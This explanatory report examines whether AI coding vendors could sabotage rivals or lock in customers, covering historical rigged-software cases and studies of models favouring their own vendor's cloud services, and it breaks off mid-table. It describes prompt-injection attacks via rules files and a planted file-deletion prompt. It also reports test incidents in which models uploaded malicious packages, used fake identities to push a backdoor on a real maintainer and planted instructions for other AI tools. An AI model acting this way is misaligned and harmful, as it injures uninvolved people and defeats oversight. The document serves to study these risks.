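# Model-specific sabotage and vendor lock-in in AI-generated code

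## What sabotage and lock-in in generated code would mean

AI models now write a large share of new software. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, a company that sells security testing, puts the share at roughly half of committed code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools. The vendors that supply these models and tools also have other products. Amazon and Google rent out cloud computing. OpenAI owns Statsig, a service for switching app features on and off, and Anthropic owns Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Some of the vendors' customers build competing AI models.

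This mix of roles raises two worries. One is sabotage, where a vendor's model, or the service around it, might deliberately harm a competing company or model. The other is lock-in, where switching is so expensive or difficult that a customer stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Unlike sabotage, lock-in can happen without anyone intending it.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next fragment is, given the text so far, then picking one and adding it to the end. Program code is text, so the same procedure can produce a working function. The probabilities come from training on huge collections of human writing, including public code. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes one such collection, The Stack, whose first version holds 6 terabytes of source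 files in 358 programming languages. The paper adds that outsiders often know little about what else a model was trained on.

*How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that prediction learned this way is not enough on its own. Developers therefore train the model further, on examples of good answers and by rewarding the answers they want more of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques used after the initial training. When a request leaves something open, such as which database to use, the model fills the gap with whatever all this training has made likely, even if nobody wrote a rule for it.

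A coding agent can run and edit code as well as produce text on request. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in which an agent is given a failing test. The agent runs the test, reads the relevant files, edits one and runs the test again, continuing until it passes. After every step, it sends the whole history back to the model, which chooses the next step. They cite a count of more than 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from five leading agents in six months.

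The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. The harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and permissions, does this for it. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses and found the same seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the permissions, the coordination of helper agents and the means of adding extensions. Some very small versions deliberately left one part out. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

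The harness can greatly affect a model's performance. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in the OpenCode harness and 12% in Cursor. The test had 50 tasks, so the gap is only about five tasks and the exact ratio deserves little weight.

### Where a vendor can shape the result

A model can be influenced most deeply during training. CSET's *Controlling Large Language Models* lists the initial training data, later fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning that rewards good answers as points of control, along with the prompts and outputs of the finished model. CSET calls today's methods "more like sledgehammers than scalpels".

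Instructions to a finished model are quicker to change. A vendor usually places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's prompt. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the user's prompt is only a small part of what the model receives. It also reports that Anthropic deleted more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A vendor can evidently rewrite most of these instructions without visibly changing how well the code works.

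Some of this added material covers the vendor's own products. Claude Code ships with the *Claude API skill*, a package of reference material for building on Anthropic's services. It loads automatically when a project already uses Anthropic's software library or when the user asks for help with the Claude API, but not for code that uses another AI company's library, such as OpenAI's. Developers working with Anthropic's services therefore get current documentation without asking, while those working with a competitor's rely on what the model learned in training or looks up. Anthropic publishes both the package and the rule for loading it.

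A vendor can also run separate filters that block requests or change answers. It also controls the harness, including the default settings and the choice of tools. Harnesses change often. The five that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and in one of their examples an update installs automatically. They note that users who see quality fall after an update usually blame the model, so a customer who suspects sabotage may well be blaming the model for a change in the harness.

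### Four routes to harming a rival

Suppose a developer at a small company with an online shop asks a coding agent to add a message queue so that buyers don't have to wait while the shop sends a confirmation email. A message queue is a service that holds jobs until another part of the program is free to do them. The developer doesn't say which product to use.

The agent has a real choice to make between tools. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a survey from the research firm Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) put open-ended requests to Claude Code in 20 categories. No tool dominated the background jobs category. Among 55 clear picks, the agent chose BullMQ 14 times, Inngest 13 times and Celery 10 times. In 39% of the responses in this category it made no clear pick, often because it asked a question first.

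**The rival is the customer and gets worse code.** Suppose the company behind the shop also trains AI models, which the vendor could work out from the account or from the files the agent reads. The agent then delivers a queue that loses orders under heavy traffic, or it works at a lower effort setting and misses a mistake it would otherwise have caught. If the vendor does this on purpose without disclosing it, this is silent degradation, unlike an announced refusal to do certain work. That difference is part of what is at issue in the closest documented case, Anthropic's restrictions on its Claude Fable 5 model.

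**The code misleads the rival's model.** Here the queue works, but months later the company asks another vendor's model to review it. Source code contains text that doesn't affect how the program runs but that a language model still reads, such as comments and variable names. Some of that text could work as a prompt injection, which a model mistakes for an instruction. Or the code could be an adversarial example, altered slightly so that the reviewing model misses a flaw. The vendor gains only if the trick works on the rival's model but not on its own, because otherwise its own customers would get bad reviews too.

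**A rival trains its model on the code, and the model gets worse.** The company publishes its shop as open source, and a rival vendor collects the code, including the queue, as training data. A rival might also train directly on answers from the first vendor's model, which is called distillation. If enough of the material has the same flaw, the new model may learn to reproduce it. Ji and colleagues describe an accidental version in which insecure generated code ends up in public repositories and later models train on it. A vendor that did this deliberately through public code would risk harming its own models, since vendors tend to train on the same repositories.

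**The agent chooses its vendor's product over a rival's.** For example, it builds a message queue on the vendor's own cloud service. The code may be excellent, but a competing cloud company has lost a sale without knowing it had a chance to make one. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) studies this tendency and gives the example of a messaging task on which Amazon's Nova Pro model wrote code for Amazon's queue, while the other models shown wrote code for Google's.

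Lock-in follows from this last kind of choice. After a year, the shop's code for orders, refunds and email calls the vendor's queue, and its alarms and access rules depend on it too. To leave, the company would have to rewrite and retest all of this and risk losing some orders during the move, so switching to a cheaper queue may no longer be worth the trouble. This can happen without any faulty code, so a security review would find nothing wrong.

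### Effect, concealment and intent

Accusations of sabotage usually combine three claims: that something happens to the code, that the vendor hides it, and that the vendor intends it. Each needs its own evidence. The problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 show that some of these claims can be true when others are false.

For weeks users complained that the tool had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions, an AMD executive who called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and users who felt "gaslit" by the company's replies. In April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

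- On March 4 it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because long waits were making the program look frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent lost track of why it was doing things. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

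The effect was real, but whether Anthropic concealed it is less clear. Anthropic had explained the lower effort setting in a dialog inside the product, though most users kept the default. By its own account, it did not know about the bug, which had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. The company lowered the effort setting knowing from its tests that answers would be slightly less intelligent. The bug was unintentional, and the company chose the length limit without foreseeing the harm. "We never intentionally degrade our models," it wrote. That is believable if "degrade" means making a model worse for its own sake, but harder to reconcile with the lower effort setting if it means accepting somewhat worse answers in return for speed.

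Nothing in this account suggests that the changes singled out Anthropic's competitors. But a competitor that used Claude Code that month would have seen its code get worse, with no explanation for weeks, and could easily have wrongly concluded that it had been singled out.

Intent rarely shows in the code itself. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, compared OpenAI's agent with Anthropic's on identical requests. Claude Code made Bun, which Anthropic owns, its main recommendation in 19 of 30 responses, compared with 4 of 30 for Codex. Codex recommended Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 20 of 75 responses, and Claude Code never did. Ong nevertheless writes that the data "cannot show motive or mechanism". Evidence of motive has to come from other sources, such as internal documents, published policies or the people involved.

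### A ladder of evidence

Claims about sabotage and lock-in range from speculation to documented fact, and it helps to fix how far up each one gets.

| Rung | What it takes | For the message queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible in principle | A mechanism that nothing known rules out | A vendor can recognise a rival's account and could lower the effort setting for it |
| Shown in an experiment | Researchers produce the effect themselves and measure it | A research team trains a model that writes a worse queue for one kind of customer |
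| Found in a product | A model or tool on sale shows the effect as it comes | A commercial agent picks its vendor's queue more often than unaffiliated models do |
| Shown to be deliberate | Documents, an admission or testimony tie the effect to a decision | An instruction to favour the vendor's queue comes to light |

Each claim needs its own evidence. Proof that a commercial agent favours its vendor's queue does not support the claim that the queue will mislead a rival's model. Even the highest level of evidence, which shows that a restriction is deliberate, does not show that the vendor concealed it, because a vendor can prove a restriction is deliberate by announcing it.

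### Bugs and popularity

Two ordinary explanations compete with every suspicion of this kind, and both have a lot of evidence behind them.

Generated code is often flawed, no matter who asks for it. Veracode found a known vulnerability in the results of roughly 44% of its test tasks. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%, and on cross-site scripting, a common weakness in web pages, models passed only 15% on average. Ji and colleagues found bugs in almost half the snippets from five older models. Both sets of tasks probe for security mistakes, and Veracode sells a product, so everyday rates may be lower. Even so, if a vendor's rival uses its model to write a message queue and finds a vulnerability in the code, that is almost no evidence of what the vendor intended. Faults in the service can also make a model's output worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from Anthropic, describes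 three infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened Claude's answers, and early complaints about them were hard to tell from normal feedback.

A difference in how often customers get flawed code would count as evidence of sabotage. A tester could send the same requests from a rival's account and a neutral one, then compare how often each gets flawed code. If the neutral account gets flawed code 44% of the time and the rival 54%, the tester would need nearly 400 independent requests from each account to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level.

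When generated code seems to favour a particular tool, popularity is the default explanation, because models favour what they have seen most. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, all now old, hundreds of Python tasks without naming a library. The models used NumPy, a free library for numerical work, in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. When asked to start projects where speed matters and Python is a poor fit, they still chose Python in 58% of cases and never chose Rust, a language built for such work. They showed these preferences even though no AI vendor earns a licence fee from NumPy or Python.

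AI assistants may also make popular programming languages more popular. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages and found much higher success rates in the mainstream ones. If developers then move to the languages that AI handles well, the next models will have even more code in those languages to learn from. Gu and colleagues leave open how much AI adds to the advantages that popular languages already had.

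An agent might therefore build the shop's queue on Amazon's service because so much public code does. To check for this, researchers can give the same task to models whose makers have no cloud service to promote, and count only how much more often the tested model picks its own maker's service. Catal and colleagues do this, but they warn that the comparison cannot fully remove the effects of market dominance, better documentation or a service that suits the task. They also do not treat the remaining difference as evidence of intent.

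## Earlier cases of rigged software and supply-chain attacks

Competitors and regulators have accused software companies of rigging code against rivals. In two well-documented cases, outsiders found the exact instructions responsible, but working out why the company had put them there took much longer.

### Microsoft's AARD code

In the early 1990s Windows ran on top of DOS, the text-based operating system that started the computer and managed its files, and customers bought the two separately. Microsoft sold MS-DOS, and Digital Research, which later merged into Novell, sold a competitor called DR DOS that ran the same programs.

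In December 1991 Microsoft sent testers a late beta version of Windows 3.1. Those who ran it on DR DOS saw a message about a "non-fatal error", with advice to contact Microsoft's beta support. They could press a key to carry on, but by default Windows quit.

Schulman (1993), in *Examining the Windows AARD Detection Code*, traced the message to a block of code containing the initials AARD. Microsoft had put the code into five otherwise unrelated programs, encrypted much of it and added tricks to defeat debuggers. The code ran checks on DOS's internal memory, most of which any decent imitation of MS-DOS would pass. Every version of MS-DOS also passed the best-hidden check, which tested the form in which DOS stored certain addresses, but every version of DR DOS failed it.

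Schulman tested whether Windows needed those addresses in that form by rewriting them in a genuine MS-DOS so that they looked different but still pointed to the same places. Windows and all the other software in the trial ran as before, and only the AARD code and Schulman's own copy of its test detected the change. The retail version of Windows 3.1 still contained the AARD code and ran it at every start, but with a single byte set to suppress the message.

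Microsoft vice president Brad Silverberg defended the code in a letter included in *Microsoft Answer to AARD*, published by Dr. Dobb's. He wrote that Microsoft tested Windows only on its own DOS and wanted to warn people who used an untested one. He said the odd wording in the beta was meant to make testers call in, so that Microsoft could check for false alarms. "Of course the code was concealed," he added, since an imitation could otherwise have evaded the check. Some of this is plausible, since the code tested for MS-DOS without naming a competitor, and Microsoft disabled the message before the product went on sale. But the message reported a nonexistent error instead of warning users that their system was untested.

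The best evidence of motive came out in a lawsuit by Caldera, which had bought DR DOS. *Caldera, Inc. v Microsoft Corp* (Benson, 1999), the judge's opinion on several of Microsoft's motions, sets out Caldera's evidence, including internal emails from September 1991. In one, a Microsoft employee wrote that Windows 3.1 should run only on MS-DOS or a licensed version of it. In another, an executive proposed to "detect dr 6 and refuse to load", with an error message that would have looked like a technical fault. That plan was harsher than the message testers saw, so the email doesn't settle what the AARD code was for, but it makes it hard to accept Silverberg's statement that Microsoft never deliberately created incompatibilities. The Register (1999) reported that the judge let the claims about real and apparent incompatibilities go forward. The companies settled in January 2000, before trial.

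The code was easier to work out than its reputation suggests. In *The AARD Code*, Chappell (1999), who was outside Microsoft, recalls noticing it and working out its tests in a single day, 17 April 1992, and describing them publicly that June. (Chappell discloses having worked indirectly for Caldera on the lawsuit, though not on this code.) Chappell did not learn that the message had affected DR DOS users in particular until 30 May 1993, more than a year after working out exactly what the code checked.

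### Intel's compiler

Intel's compiler is the closest precedent for sabotage in generated code, because it too generated code that went into other companies' products. A compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that a processor runs. Programs built with Intel's compiler also ran on compatible processors from its rivals AMD and VIA, but often more slowly than those chips could have run them.

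Agner Fog, who tests how fast processors run different kinds of code, explained the mechanism on a blog. The compiler could put several versions of the same routine into a program, each suited to chips with different abilities. When the program ran, a small piece of code called a dispatcher picked one. Checking which instructions the chip supported would have been enough to choose a version, but the dispatcher also read the maker's name stored in the chip. If the name was not Intel's, it usually picked the slowest version.

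Agner Fog could prove this because the stored name on a VIA chip can be changed while everything else stays the same. On such a chip, Fog ran AMD's mathematics library, one version of which AMD had built with an Intel compiler. Among the functions with the most marked differences, labelling the chip as Intel improved performance by 6% to 15%, so AMD was distributing code that held back its own processors. Fog's later summary, *Intel's "cripple AMD" function*, reports the same effect in the popular programs Mathematica, Mathcad and Matlab, and suggests that AMD's engineers may have missed the problem for years.

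In 2005, AMD sued Intel, accusing it of rigging its compiler to make programs run slowly on AMD chips. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, filed its own complaint against Intel in December 2009. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) dates the compiler change to 2003, shortly before AMD released a chip that equalled or beat Intel's. Buyers who saw programs run slowly on AMD machines blamed AMD. Several organisations built their standard speed tests with Intel's compiler, which skewed the results in Intel's favour, and Intel then advertised those results as realistic. The FTC also alleged that Intel deliberately misled software developers about what caused the slowdown and whether they could fix it.

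Intel settled in August 2010, and the FTC approved the final order that November. Intel had to tell customers when its compiler used a feature on Intel chips but not on rival chips that also had it, back up its performance claims, and set up a $10 million fund for customers who had relied on its statements and wanted to rebuild their software with another compiler. It did not have to make the compiler treat all chips alike. The order was stricter about chip design. Intel could not make a design change that slowed a competing product unless it could show a real benefit to its own, and the FTC did not need to prove bad intent.

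Because Intel settled, no court decided whether the compiler broke the law. The remedy suggests that the regulator objected mostly to what Intel failed to disclose. A company can have good reasons to tune its tools for its own products first, and Anthropic's Claude API skill is a mild, openly declared example. Intel's dispatcher went further because it ignored features that the rival chip already had, and customers didn't know.

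### Thompson's compiler

Anyone with the source code of Windows or of Intel's dispatcher could have seen the check for a rival's product. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a program's source code does not always reveal hidden behavior.

Thompson imagined a compiler that recognises when it is compiling Unix's login program and adds a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would soon spot this, so he added a second trick: the compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both tricks into the new copy. The author can then delete them from the source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but the rigged compiler still passes both tricks on whenever it compiles a new version of itself. Checking source code is not enough if the compiler can't be trusted. One remedy, diverse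 double-compiling, uses a second, independent compiler to check whether the first one matches its source code.

Thompson's argument applies to language models in one respect, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code. But an AI vendor's customer is better off than a compiler's user, because a coding agent usually produces source code that a developer can read and test before using it, while a compiler produces machine code, which few people ever look at.

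### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Outsiders can rig trusted software too, if they can get write access. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the system that built the company's Orion software, which large organisations use to monitor their networks, and added a backdoor during the build. SolarWinds then signed the result and shipped it as a normal update from March 2020. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

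About 18,000 customers installed the same tainted file, but the White House later said the attackers went further at nine federal agencies and around 100 companies, well under 1% of the total. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and shut itself down if it detected certain security products. It went unnoticed for about nine months, until the security company FireEye found it that December while investigating the theft of its own tools.

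The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool found in most versions of Linux, gained access by contributing useful work. In 2021, when one volunteer maintained the project, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending fixes. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to share control, and Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version containing the hidden backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a matching secret key run commands through the remote login service.

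Part of the attack was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, so people who read only the source code had little chance of seeing it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted a compromised version. He was investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should.

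### Attacks through AI coding tools

The 2025 compromise of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, was an ordinary supply-chain attack except for its payload, a prompt telling the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. An outsider used a poorly restricted access token to add the prompt to the public code of the assistant's extension for a popular editor, and Amazon released a version containing it on 17 July. People had installed the extension more than 900,000 times, though not all of them had the compromised version. Amazon said that a syntax error kept the added code from running and that no customer resources were affected. Outside researchers and the news site 404 Media made the compromise public about six days after the release.

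A few months earlier, in March 2025, the security company Pillar Security had shown that an attacker could sabotage generated code without changing the coding tool. Many coding agents read a rules file, a set of standing instructions that a team stores with its project and often copies from public sources. Pillar reported that invisible characters in such a file could carry instructions that people would not see but that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two popular coding tools, would follow. In its demonstration, the agent added a harmful script to a web page and did not mention the script in its reply to the user. The makers of both tools responded that users were responsible for reviewing what they accepted. Pillar did not report any victims.

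Both cases show that a vendor may be innocent when its agent writes harmful code. If the shop in the earlier example had copied a poisoned rules file, the agent might have written a bad message queue every time for that shop but not for other customers.

### Models that attacked during tests

In the summer of 2026, two separate sets of incidents came to light in which AI models attacked real targets while being tested. They are easy to confuse because both involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the press covered them within days of each other.

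The first set of incidents came from Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic reports that in one incident Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which Python programmers download code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest of the three happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

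Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. The search missed some records, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a scan of roughly 481 million records found no other case as serious.

The second set took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise across seven models, with the vendors' misuse filters switched off. In nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise.

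In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. It also planted instructions where it reasoned that other people's AI coding tools might pick them up. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours. The maintainer refused the change. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed traffic through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

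Nobody had asked the model to do this. It was trying to finish a hard exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means. One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, as it often stated in its reasoning. In AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious change, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so it could do no damage.

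With about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit section saying not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it took a CLAUDE.md file, which programmers use to give instructions to Claude Code, as a sign that the maintainer was itself an AI. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that this would hurt real people. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this newer OpenAI model attacked more often than its predecessors in a separate set of simulations.

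These results show that a model can now write malicious code, disguise it and argue for its acceptance without anyone at the vendor wanting it to. In the AARD and Intel cases, by contrast, if the code was built to disadvantage a rival, someone at the company had decided to build it that way. A well-hidden flaw in code generated for a rival would therefore no longer prove that a person had planned it. However, the settings in which models did this were extreme, and nothing suggests that the targets were competitors of Anthropic or OpenAI.

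### What a vendor could do to a deployed model

A 2026 court case dealt directly with possible tampering by a vendor. The US Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift certain limits on military use of Claude. The law behind the label covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system or add an unwanted function to it, and the government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during operations.

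Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied in a sworn declaration in March that the company has no access to Claude once it runs inside a closed government system. He said that there was no remote off switch and that the government would have to approve and install any update. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation and wrote that a company's open insistence on limits was no basis for inferring that it might become a saboteur. In a parallel case, an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter.

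The dispute was about what Anthropic could do in future, not about anything it had done. The arrangement described in the declaration is also unusual, because most customers use a model that runs on the vendor's or a cloud company's servers, and they neither approve nor install its updates.

### What carries over to generated code

| Case | Who could change the code | What set off the harm | How it came to light | How long that took |
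| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AARD | Microsoft | Running the Windows beta on a rival's DOS | Outsiders took the code apart | 4 months; 21 until wide publicity |
| Intel's compiler | Intel | A chip that named another maker | AMD's lawsuit; later, tests with a changed maker's name | About 2 years until the lawsuit |
| Thompson's compiler | The compiler's author | Compiling the login program or the compiler itself | Thompson described it | Does not apply |
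| SolarWinds | Intruders in the build system | Installation, a waiting period and no unwelcome security product | FireEye investigated a theft | About 9 months |
| XZ Utils | A co-maintainer with a false identity | A login attempt with the attacker's key | An engineer looked into slow logins | About 5 weeks |
| Amazon Q | An outsider with a stray access token | Use of the bad version (it failed) | Outside researchers and the press | About 6 days |
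| Rules file | Anyone who could add a file to the project | An agent reading the file | Pillar Security demonstrated it | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's tests | The model, through an accidental internet connection | A security exercise | Searches of old test records | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three; 7 for the fourth |
| AISI's tests | The model could propose changes; the maintainer decided | A hard exercise with open internet access | The maintainer's refusal and a traffic alert | Up to 3 days |

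In both vendor cases, the rival took the blame. Testers had reason to think DR DOS was faulty, and buyers thought AMD's chips were slow. The same could easily happen with generated code. If an agent writes poor code for connecting to a competing cloud service, the developer may well conclude that the service is hard to use.

The way people found the rigged code in these earlier cases carries over least to coding agents. Chappell, Fog and Freund each examined a copy of software that many others also had, so once one of them had found the responsible instructions, anyone could check the finding on their own machine. A coding agent writes something different each time, and the condition that determines who gets worse code would be in the model or on the vendor's servers, not in the code the customer receives. To show that a rival gets worse code than others, a tester would need to compare many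 answers from different accounts.

This variability would also make sabotage harder. Every program that used Intel's dispatcher contained the code Intel had written. A vendor trying to plant a particular flaw through an AI model could not be sure that the model would write it, that the developer would accept it or that the customer's tests would miss it. A general drop in quality would be easier to cause than a precise backdoor.

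Vendors still ship some parts of an AI coding tool to everyone as identical files, including editor extensions and much of the harness. The old methods work for these parts, and in the Amazon Q case they worked within days. Schulman could examine Microsoft's dormant code in 1993 because it was still in every retail copy of Windows 3.1. But a vendor can change the models and instructions it hosts and change them back a week later, leaving the customer with only the code that the agent wrote in between.

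## How often generated code picks the vendor's own services

A program that uses an outside service imports the provider's library or contacts the provider's web address, so researchers can collect thousands of generated programs and count how often each provider appears. Favouritism between services is therefore much easier to measure than a hidden flaw. The difficulty is estimating how often each service would have appeared without any favouritism.

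### Most models lean towards Google and Amazon

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the first large count in *The Invisible Hand*. They gathered 30 scenarios in which a program needs an outside service, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting, and split them into 145 specific requirements. For each scenario they listed at least five services from different providers, counting free libraries as well as paid cloud products. They turned this material into 17,014 prompts, gave them to seven models from six companies and analysed 591,083 valid responses.

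Some prompts asked for new code and supplied none. To see how unevenly each model spread its choices here, Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality:

$$GI = \frac{2\,(1x_1 + 2x_2 + \dots + nx_n)}{nT} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of providers that appeared in the scenario, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the model used provider *i*, with the providers sorted from least to most used, and *T* is the total for all providers. A score of 0 means the model used all of them equally, and scores near 1 mean it used one almost exclusively. Suppose ten providers appear in 90 answers, and one of them gets 81 while the other nine get one each. The sum in brackets is then 855, and the index is 2 × 855 / (10 × 90) − 11/10, or 0.80.

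That is the median in the study. All the models concentrated their choices to a similar degree, with averages ranging from 0.77 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V2.5. Speech recognition was the most lopsided scenario, with an average of 0.91 and Google's service in more than 78% of the programs. Login systems were among the most even, at 0.66.

The index doesn't show which company benefits, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 15 scenarios in which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offer a service. Most models preferred Amazon most often, followed by Google, and rarely preferred Microsoft. Google's own Gemini-1.5-Flash preferred Google in 8 of the 15. Meta's Llama-3.1-405b also leaned towards Google over Amazon, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model used Google's speech service in 98.6% of its answers, though neither company has an obvious reason to send customers to Google.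 These results show provider bias across the industry, which is different from a vendor's model favouring its own vendor.

The wording of the prompts is a weakness. Asking for code that uses "open-source services" is an odd way to request cloud hosting and may have biased the choice towards certain providers.

### Replacing a service the user had already chosen

The remaining prompts included code that already used a particular service. They asked the model to fix a bug, translate the code into Java, add tests, add a function or remove dead code. For these tasks Zhang and colleagues calculated a modification ratio:

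$$MR = \frac{N_m}{N} \times 100\%$$

The models swapped the user's service for one from another provider in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama-3.1-405b to 3.9% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Most swaps happened in debugging and translation tasks, while the rate for adding tests or functions was 0.3%. The paper's rates of 25% to 39% come from a trial of remedies on a small set of prompts, many of them picked because they had already triggered a swap.

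A 2% rate is low, but a swap can be costly and easy to miss. The study began when a researcher asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to debug a program built on Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. The model returned a program that used Google's paid speech recognition service instead. In the team's user test, 87% of participants didn't directly notice such a change and accepted the code.

Google was the most common replacement, but it accounted for only 14.9% of the swaps, and the rest went to a wide range of providers. Microsoft's services were replaced most often, making up 11.5% of the total. The swaps didn't follow the models' preferences in new code, which suggests that many were side effects of heavy rewriting. In the trial of remedies, naming the service and telling the model to keep it cut the rate of swaps by about 20 percentage points on average, while asking the model to be fair and objective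 didn't help.

### Subtracting what other models would have picked

Catal and colleagues built VIBench, a benchmark that tests for self-favouring by comparing vendors' models with unaffiliated ones. The figures below come from the 1 December 2026 version of their paper.

VIBench has 20 scenarios, including file storage, reading scanned documents and passing messages between programs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba offer a suitable service for all of them, and IBM does for most. Each scenario contains four small tasks, and each task comes in three forms: a plain request, a piece of code with gaps to fill, and a request that lists suitable services. Thirteen models answered every prompt five times, producing 15,600 programs. Ten of the models are affiliated, meaning that their vendor's services are among the options. The other three, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast Reasoning,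 are controls with no tie to any of the five providers.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Identify the provider in each program from its imports, web addresses and service names. If a program uses several providers, split the credit between them.
2. Work out how often the affiliated model picks its own vendor's services.
3. Work out how often each control picks that same vendor's services on the same tasks, and average the three results.
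4. Subtract the controls' average from the affiliated model's rate.

Suppose a cloud company's model answers ten requests for a message queue and uses its own vendor's queue six times. On the same requests, the three controls use that queue 3, 4 and 2 times, an average of 3. The vertical integration bias on this task is 60% minus 30%, or +30 points. On ten requests for file storage, the model picks its own vendor four times, while the controls pick that vendor 5, 6 and 4 times, an average of 5. The bias on this task is 40% minus 50%, or −10 points, which means the model picks its own vendor less often than the controls do. Over both tasks, the model's rate is 50% and the controls' is 40%, so the overall bias is +10 points.

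Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its programs. The three control models, which are not affiliated with Google, used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of theirs, an average of 28.2%. Gemini's bias is the difference, +18.8 points, which means that about 19 more programs in every 100 used Google's services than if an unaffiliated model had written them.

The three controls give quite different results, so the choice of controls affects the measured bias. Catal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with every possible subset of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias was positive in every case, ranging from +13.3 to +28.1 points.

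### Results for single requests and agent runs

The team also tested seven affiliated models and the three controls as coding agents. In each of 2,000 runs, an agent built a small project of ten files. Four of those files correspond to the four tasks in the single-request test, so the two settings can be compared directly.

| Model | Vendor | Bias in single requests (points) | Bias in agent runs (points) |
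| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
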